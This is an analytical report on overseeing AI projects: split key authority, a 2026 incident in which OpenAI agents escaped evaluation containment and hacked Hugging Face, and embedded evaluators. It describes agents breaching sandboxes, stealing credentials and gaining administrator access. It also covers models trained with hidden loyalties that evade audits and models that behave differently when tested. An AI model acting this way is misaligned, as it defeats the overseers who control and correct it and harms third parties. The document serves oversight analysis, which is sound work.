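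Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating a signing machine requires credentials from three of seven outside officers. The officers cannot have ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company whose working keys the machine signs. Seven other outsiders hold shares of a backup key. Rebuilding it takes five of them, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. According to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), participants in the key ceremonies follow a script and record every departure from it while cameras film from several angles. Anyone can watch live, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invites observers to read the draft script beforehand.

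Olaf Kolkman, one of the Virginia officers, published a statement of what he had witnessed, *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* (2017). He confirmed that everyone had followed the script. He also took home one of two retired software disks and checked on his own computer that its fingerprint matched the published one. He added that he had not reviewed the code or the changes in the new version. He could therefore vouch for which software was on that disk, but not for whether it was safe.

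Outsiders can fill part of that gap, because IANA publishes the software and anyone can examine it and test the resulting signatures. But witnesses cannot see inside the sealed machine or rule out a copy of the key somewhere else. They also leave when the ceremony ends, while nearly everything needed to use the key stays on site. IANA's policy requires each site to store all the components that activate its machines. The officers' smartcards are kept there in safe deposit boxes, and the policy states the PIN they all share, 11223344, so each officer controls only a metal key to a box in the operator's building.

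The locks still make secret access harder. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out a government-grade lock before one ceremony could go ahead. An operator trying to open the boxes secretly would have to get past guards and cameras, do similar work, and hide the damage. Departures from the script are harder to interpret, because harmless ones are common. An officer writing in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025) remarked that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without a departure.

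The pandemic showed how the formal rule could be followed while serving its purpose less well. In April 2020 most of the officers could not travel. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported that four of them sent their safe deposit keys to staff, who would act for them. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) said that different employees would look after the keys and that the officers would take part by video. The machine would still get its three credentials, but people working for one organisation would hold all of them. ICANN also planned to sign nine months of material instead of three, so it would not need the officers again that year.

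ICANN announced all this in advance, its board approved it, and the officers had agreed to hand over their keys. It was a sensible response to an emergency. But the machine checks only the number of cards, so it would have accepted the same three cards from staff who had taken them without permission. An AI project would have emergencies too, and a host government could offer to hold its partners' shares until the crisis passed.

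The root key is also much easier to guard than a model. It has essentially one permitted use, signing a short list of other keys, and anybody can compare the result with what the script called for. If three governments unlock a model for medical research, there is no short list they can check afterwards to confirm that nobody used it for anything else.

### One party behind several votes

Kolkman called the odds of collusion minimal because different people control each layer of security. Independence matters just as much in an AI project. Suppose three of five governments must agree before a model can be used, and each independently has a 10% chance of agreeing to a disastrous use. The chance that at least three agree is about 0.9%. Now suppose all five follow the advice of the same AI system, and there is a 10% chance that somebody has corrupted it. The chance that at least three agree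 rises to 10%, although the same people hold the same shares and the threshold is still three.

Staff and information can also link the parties. Government delegates may depend on engineers whom the lead country employs, and a board of experts can judge only the test results it knows about. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site, which would make results harder to hide. But she would also let the team that estimates the risk use the project's own models for forecasting, if the board approves. A model could then influence the estimate used to decide its future. She would keep the person who carries out emergency halts away from the model in case it manipulates them, and the people who vote could benefit from the same protection.

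In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group could seize power if AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help.

One route in the report is a hidden loyalty, where someone secretly trains a model to serve a particular person or group but otherwise behave normally. The head of a project might have enough access to do this. The model would then help build its successors and could pass the loyalty on to them. Armed forces and ministries might adopt those successors after ordinary tests found nothing wrong, and the loyalty might not show until its beneficiary tried to take power.

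Exclusive access is another route, and it does not require corrupting the model. A project's leaders could have the strongest systems months before anyone else and set many copies to work on political strategy, cyberattacks or weapons. Potential opponents would have weaker systems and might not know what the new ones could do.

Split authority can fail to stop these dangers. Five honest governments could follow every rule and still unlock a model that secretly served one official. With exclusive access, the people who trained the model could use it for their own ends before the governments voted. Forethought's plan partly addresses each danger. The founders would vote on the model's values, including a ban on loyalty to any one country or person, and the split weights would limit who could run it. But a vote on the model's values does not show that training produced them, and the weights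 cannot stay locked while engineers are training the model.

The argument about coups is a forecast, and such a plot could fail in many ordinary ways. An insider would need unusual access, colleagues might notice odd data or unexplained computing, and the model's loyalty might fade in later training. Davidson and his co-authors think developers can reduce the risk by auditing models for hidden loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties. How much audits would help depends on what the auditors can see. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports tests in which auditors who did not know the beneficiary found nothing by questioning the model, while checking the training data uncovered the loyalty. A founder who can only talk to the finished model is therefore poorly placed to detect a hidden loyalty, and one who can read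 the training data still has to find out whether the builders have handed over all of it.

### Checking the shares and checking the parties

A clerk could check much of the formal division of authority. Each government can prove once a year that it still has its share, as the root key's backup holders do. Observers can count votes, compare the software with a published fingerprint, and record who was in the room. These checks take little effort and require no knowledge of AI, so even an outmatched overseer can do them.

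Voting records don't show whether the governments acted independently. Forty unanimous votes in a row could mean that the governments agreed, that one pressured the rest, or that all had read the same misleading briefing. An overseer can look for warning signs by checking who pays the delegates' advisers, whether any government has ever refused a request, and whether each uses AI tools from a different supplier. It could also plant a flaw in a practice safety case and see which governments find it without consulting one another. If they all missed it, someone would have to judge whether they shared a blind spot or the flaw was too hard to find.

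Still, this is a smaller task than judging everything the project does, and the members already have some of the answers. A government knows whether another has threatened it over a vote, and whether its own officials kept its share or lent it to someone. But it may not know whether the AI system advising those officials has a hidden loyalty, and asking the other governments will not help if they use the same system.

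### When rivals would watch one another

Forethought expects the members to solve much of this without an outside inspector. Like Madison's rival departments, each member would fear losing its power to the others, so it would probably demand checks at the start of the project. Forethought adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random.

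That second argument works only where the median leader has some power. Under the proposed voting rule, the United States has a majority for ordinary decisions, so the views of the other eight leaders do not affect the result. If an American president wanted to misuse the project, the only protections would be the list of major decisions, the switches, and the shares.

For the split to work, the founders would also have to want different things. Five of the nine already share intelligence as the Five Eyes alliance, and with one more partner they would have the six needed to unlock the weights. Most of the nine rely on American military protection, so they might be unwilling to accuse the United States even if they watched it closely. The founders might also all gain from a breach that harmed only countries outside the project. China would be the most suspicious observer, but although it would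 be welcome to join, it would not be a founder and so would not have a switch or a share.

Monitoring also requires access. A founder that hosts a data centre can post its own engineers there and read its own meters, but it would see much less of the half of the project's computing that is on American soil. Any observers it sends could steal secrets or be targeted by spies, and Forethought itself lists weaker security among the drawbacks of involving more countries. The project might reasonably limit what observers can see, for the same reasons that states limit what nuclear inspectors can see.

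Finally, a founder needs a way to act on what it finds. Forethought notes that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold processors or the machines that make them. That threat is strongest while the project is being built. Withholding a Dutch lithography machine slows the supply of future chips but doesn't affect those already running, so it would come too late against a partner that had just taken over a data centre with a finished AGI inside. The founders would then have only the kill switches, and they would need to know that the switches worked. A government could test them by cutting the power to part of a data centre without warning and having its own engineer read the meter.

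## Containment rules at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a simpler limit to keep than a joint project that must count votes and key shares. While it tested its models' hacking skills, the models were supposed to stay off the internet and away from anyone else's computers. A model either reaches an outside system or it doesn't, so nobody needs a unit of computing or a definition of research to recognise a breach. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion within days. OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible about nine days after the break-in.

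### Who noticed, and when

The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Of the tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and Fortune (2026) reported that the experts who built the test thought a few might be impossible. Models that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

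Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees models reaching the internet against the rules | |
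| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | |
| 8 July | Models regain internet access after repairs | |
| 11–13 July | | Models run code on the company's servers until staff stop them |
| 16 July | | The company announces the intrusion, which it has already reported to law enforcement |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation | |
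| 20 July | Staff connect the activity to Hugging Face | The company learns who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | |

The exact day Hugging Face detected the intrusion is uncertain. On a Thursday, it announced that it had done so "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The intrusion ended on Monday 13 July, so Hugging Face probably detected it that day or over the weekend before.

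The date of its report to the authorities is also unclear. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, reports that a call to the FBI came before OpenAI's first contact about the attack. At the end of July, Forlini (2026) still listed the date among the open questions in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

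Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's account at a security conference in August. On 16 July OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement and asked whether it was among the victims. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them, which is how OpenAI discovered that both companies were investigating the same incident. Reuters' sources put the first contact between the companies on 20 July instead. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

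In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. This is true of the 19 July alert, which concerned OpenAI's network, but the team needed Hugging Face's help to learn that the same models had attacked another company.

The attack also involved roughly 700 agents, rather than the one or two that earlier accounts had suggested, according to a review by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI set the incident period as 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the sightings in May and most of the models' later attacks on OpenAI's own network, which lasted until 19 July.

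### The warnings inside OpenAI

The team that saw models on the internet in late May could recognise a clear breach without having to add up totals or interpret a doubtful category. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how the models had been communicating or why it mattered. They made repairs, the evaluations resumed, and the models were back on the internet by 8 July.

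OpenAI's monitoring tool also worked on 27 June. Responders traced its alert to agents moving through the network, then decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI had now completed the first of the three steps in enforcement, noticing a breach, twice before the attack on Hugging Face. It lacked a rule requiring whoever saw a breach to tell someone with the authority and the duty to halt the tests.

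OpenAI has been fairly frank about this. In its technical report it wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary published the same day it wrote "should have". It also disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, which outsiders were unlikely to discover. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and nothing in the published accounts contradicts that. The breach was unintentional, as it was with the NSA's alert list, but some people at OpenAI had seen it happen, while most of the NSA's staff had not seen theirs.

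Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these evaluations. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI has since improved the software using lessons from the incident. An alert would also have helped only if the response to it had been better than the one in June.

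According to Axios, the agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool's sensors. An overseer who relied on that tool's records would need to know whether anyone had used the credentials to interfere with it.

### Why a yes-or-no limit needs testing

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment before using it, and the models had no direct internet access. The limit was formally in force throughout July. A log showing no outside contact could mean that the barrier was sound or that no model had yet tried hard enough to get through it, and reading the log more carefully cannot show which is true.

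Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 trial runs end without an escape. If each run had a 0.03% chance of escape, 10,000 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But about 1,200 agents shared messages during the July incident, and if each had a 0.03% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be 30%. One escape can be enough, since the agents in July told one another what they had found.

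Even that calculation holds only if the next model behaves like the last one. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack tried to probe its surroundings more often as one of its training runs went on. A barrier that held against a weaker or less persistent model may fail against its successor, so test results go out of date with each new model, while a concrete wall or a count of chips is unaffected.

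### Why the victim raised the better alarm

Hugging Face could spot a problem more easily than OpenAI because strangers had no business running code on its production servers, so any sign of them was suspicious whatever their purpose. OpenAI's test was meant to produce attacks, so its staff had to pick out forbidden hacking from a great deal of permitted hacking in the records. Four people told Reuters that the number of simultaneous tests made it difficult for employees to monitor everything.

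The two companies also had different incentives. Hugging Face was losing private data, whereas OpenAI would have lost time and results by stopping an evaluation. None of the published accounts suggests that OpenAI's staff ignored a danger they understood, but an organisation that loses something with every halt will tend to want more evidence before ordering one. Fire-alarm oversight is strong here because it leaves detection to the people harmed, who have more reason to act.

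The alarm had limits, though. It came about seven weeks after the first forbidden connection, because a model that only reads a web page harms nobody who would complain. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but only OpenAI's records could show whose they were. Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped. It found the intrusion with AI tools and used more of them to analyse over 17,000 recorded events in hours. OpenAI's models also got into accounts on four other services. Some of those services' owners may never have noticed, and OpenAI undertook to notify all of them itself.

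Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. Any overseer could face the same obstacle, and an inspectorate that rents its AI from the companies it inspects might face it at a worse moment.

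### Two pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was tightening controls on network access and permissions and halting its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and earn rewards for success. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the changes as part of a rewrite of the company's safety rules. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. By 26 August some work was slowly resuming, but the largest run was still on hold, which the company said was a significant setback to its research.

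The new controls closed some of the gaps that the July incident had exposed. OpenAI now required the software that reads models' reasoning to run during all training and evaluations in which models use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models it had named in July. For the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Staff now had to justify continuing, whereas in June the evaluation had continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

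Then, in September, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The second failure is strong evidence that the August repairs were not enough. It also suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to act, since it paused work over limited access but had continued work after the sightings in May.

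### The November rules

*Managing frontier AI risk* set out new rules, four of which concern containment. All four are more concrete than a promise to be careful, but an outsider could confirm some more fully than others.

The first rule bars live internet access during frontier training. An inspector could trace the cables and compare a network tap's record with the list of permitted connections, much as Cankaya proposes for data centres. An outsider who cannot enter the building has little evidence to check. Other companies' logs might show access by OpenAI's models, but Hugging Face had such logs and still could not identify the source. The rule covers training, which is when the first known escape happened in May, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation, so an inspector would also need to check the connections used for testing.

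Under the second rule, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. The company could show outsiders the number of attempts, the weaknesses found and the time taken to repair them. An outsider could check the testing better by planting weaknesses without telling the testers. If the models found 18 of 20 planted weaknesses and 9 real ones, their detection rate would be about 90%, which would suggest that they had missed roughly one real weakness. This estimate would be too optimistic if real weaknesses were harder to find than planted ones.

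Models used as testers may also not report everything they find. A model trying to escape could report most of the weaknesses and conceal one. Even an honest tester might leave behind something another model could use. On 19 July, another OpenAI model found access material left by earlier agents and used it to make itself an administrator. Planting a weakness that a model would have a reason to conceal, and comparing the findings of models from different developers, would give outsiders some evidence of whether the testers report honestly.

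The third rule provides a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This rule is the easiest to test, because an outsider could choose a job at random, order a halt without warning and time how long the output takes to stop. It is harder to confirm that every job is connected to the system, and that a model with the kind of administrator access the agents gained over part of OpenAI's infrastructure in July could not disconnect one.

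A halt that took 35 seconds would have been fast enough to make a difference. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, and Forlini dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, so they averaged one action every 20 to 25 seconds. At that rate, they would have taken only one or two more during a halt, although agents can act much faster in bursts and any programs already planted on outside servers might keep running. Staff may take 30 minutes over a severe alert, which would allow 70 to 90 actions. Both delays are far shorter than the 54 days between the first forbidden connection and the alert of 19 July. The halt system saves time only after somebody decides to use it, and on 27 June the staff on call decided not to stop.

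The last rule requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. An outsider could check that each review was dated before the step it approved, and ask whether any review had ever held a model back. Judging whether the reviewers reached the right conclusion requires much wider access, such as that of the outside assessors OpenAI engaged in November. The reviews would also have done little against the July attack, because the model behind most of it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

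### What the law can reach

OpenAI had made written commitments before the incident. On 28 May, two days after a model first reached the internet, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fitted California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Governments have since begun to ask how the company applied its rules. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

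By mid-October, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had hacked real systems during testing. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

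Whether those powers extend to a company's internal tests is disputed. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out in August that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing entirely. The Act does exempt research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's test certainly met those conditions once it reached 41 of another company's servers. But the exclusion seems to have been written for deliberate real-world trials, and OpenAI had intended to keep its test contained.

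The Commission has a stronger claim over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. Sol also took part in the attack, copying some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. If the lawyers are right about the internal model, the Commission could ask about Sol's part but not about most of the intrusion. A company could also use its most capable models for its own internal research for months before European inspectors had any right to ask whether the containment worked.

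## Evaluators placed inside AI companies to judge overall conduct

OpenAI has agreed to let a few outsiders examine models it uses only for its own research, which European inspectors may have no right to do. Such outsiders are called embedded evaluators, and they have access inside an AI company similar to an employee's. They try to judge how a company's models behave, whether its safeguards work, and whether its public statements about risk are true, rather than comparing one quantity with a cap. This is close to the judgement of overall conduct that advocates of structural limits hope to avoid.

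Outside testing used to be narrower. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that such groups have mostly worked through external interfaces, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. In his September essay on pacing, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, so these evaluators may come to check limits as well as conduct.

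### Who gets in, and on what terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Under the terms reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with much the same tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into those categories.

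Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) describes their tasks, which are more limited, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors also published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

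| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it from their reasoning | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
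| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Covers only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the group says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has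 not approved in advance.

The missing messages matter because interviews reach few people. Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 technical staff have seen a model break a rule. Interviewing 15 of the staff at random would give only about a 14% chance of reaching any of the 20. If the company approves the interviewees, the chance could fall to zero without anyone lying. An evaluator who can search the messages could find the incident if just one of the 20 mentioned it in writing.

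OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report what further access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. An unreleased research prototype did most of the hacking in July, and a public report under these terms would have had to leave it out.

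*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it mostly delays the company's embarrassment when the problem is a broken promise.

Payment is a limited concern for METR and Transluce. METR took no money from Anthropic for its main assessment, although it used free credit to run Anthropic's models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and desks. METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need fees from the companies it evaluates. However, only those companies can give it access, and several have also let it use their models for free. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered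 buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work.

### An accord with deadlines but no penalties

Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

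An audit that checks whether a model behaves as its designers intended could miss some of the worst cases. If the head of a company had secretly trained a model to be loyal to him, the model would be behaving as intended.

The accord is voluntary, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. It also had no dates until the White House published a list on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

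Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every date on the list before the auditor had examined any models. The accord also lets companies choose their own auditors. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the audits but wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. The agency could also read evidence a company had removed from the public report.

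OpenAI has presented its four pilot embedded assessments as part of keeping its White House promises, although the one-page accord contains much less about access than Altman's September pledge did.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest result of embedding so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. The evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

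METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR based this estimate largely on an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
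| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one on the main estimate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), with a range of 1.4 to 2.4 across the confidence interval.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version, which METR was able to read. The private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly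 two" would have been more informative. The public sentence may well have been true, but it left out doubts that only someone with the private version could have noticed.

Whether the company had crossed the factor-of-2 threshold depended on which analysis people chose, and evaluators with eleven weeks of access could not say with confidence whether it had, even though such a threshold looks simple to check. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

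Readers cannot follow much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, readers who previously had to trust Anthropic now have to trust METR, which has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

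More openness would not have resolved all the uncertainty. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. An embedded evaluator can come to know as much as the company does, but the company may not understand its own position well.

### Errors that outsiders caught

METR's earlier reviews were more modest and in some ways more encouraging. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and judged that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of another report, which argued that a model automating research and development in any field posed very little risk of catastrophe. The argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the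 sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An outmatched overseer could have caught that mistake too if it had access to the survey answers, because counting them requires no deep understanding of the model.

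In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises found several weaknesses that the companies' defenders hadn't known about. This is good evidence that a few outsiders can find weaknesses that even strong security teams miss, but weaker evidence about how many the outsiders missed themselves.

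Evaluators have also needed their hosts' consent to tell the public what they learned. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Choosing the better of two proposals

Access helps evaluators only if they can judge what they find. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

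Baig, Joren and Benton measured one part of this skill in *TASTE* (August 2026). Their test contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model picks one proposal from each pair, and its score is the share of picks that match experts' labels. The best model scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.

With only 92 pairs, 60% is weak evidence of any skill. Coin tosses would match at least 55 of the labels about 4% of the time, and 60% was the highest score among several models. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results count against plans to give an outmatched inspectorate AI assistants for its hardest questions, as Cankaya suggests for deciding which models belong on an approved list.

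The human figure is not very reassuring either, since it implies that a person would disagree with the experts on nearly one pair in four. People can do better by voting. If three people each match the experts' labels 77% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote will match about 87% of the time. If the judges are each right 60% of the time, voting raises that only to about 65%, and three copies of one AI model would gain even less because they tend to make the same mistakes.

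TASTE is quite different from judging an organisation, though. Its labels record experts' opinions, which can be wrong about how useful research would turn out to be. A model taking the test also sees only the proposals, while an evaluator inside a company can question the researchers, read the code and ask for another experiment. But a company under investigation might have reason to mislead the evaluator, a problem that doesn't arise with the test's proposals.

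Many questions about conduct are also simpler than questions that require research taste. For example, an evaluator can check messages and logs to find out whether anyone responded to an alert in June. The TASTE scores are more relevant to questions such as whether a new training method is safe, which the inspector of the joint AI project could not answer from a report. Embedding that inspector gives them more to read, but not the judgement needed to answer such questions.

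### Breaches that nobody set a test for

The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models can often suspect they are being evaluated, which also makes an evaluator's work harder. A model that behaves well for that reason is like a Volkswagen on test rollers, and an evaluator can respond as the West Virginia engineers did, by looking at ordinary use. Apollo's pilot includes checking whether models tried to subvert control while OpenAI's staff used them for everyday work. A model that suspected someone was reading might behave carefully there too, but it would have to do so all the time.

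A large part of the case for giving evaluators broad access is that tests of a finished model can miss serious problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs and how staff respond to a worrying sign.

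OpenAI's worst failure in the incident was that people who saw a breach did not reach anyone who would stop the tests, and nobody had set a tripwire for that. An evaluator who sat in their meetings in late May might have asked who had the authority to stop the tests. Visiting lawyers exposed the NSA's alert list with a similar question when they asked how it worked. Earlier oversight visits had missed it, however, so an evaluator's presence makes it more likely that a problem will be found but does not guarantee it.

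The length of the stay also matters. OpenAI's models had been breaking the rules for 54 days when an alert started the company's investigation. A six-week visit at a random time of year would have only about a 25% chance of overlapping with an incident that long, and a four-month visit about a 50% chance. GovAI therefore recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. METR's work at Anthropic may become something like this, since Amodei promised ongoing access. The pilots at OpenAI are much shorter, although Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

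### Guests of the company

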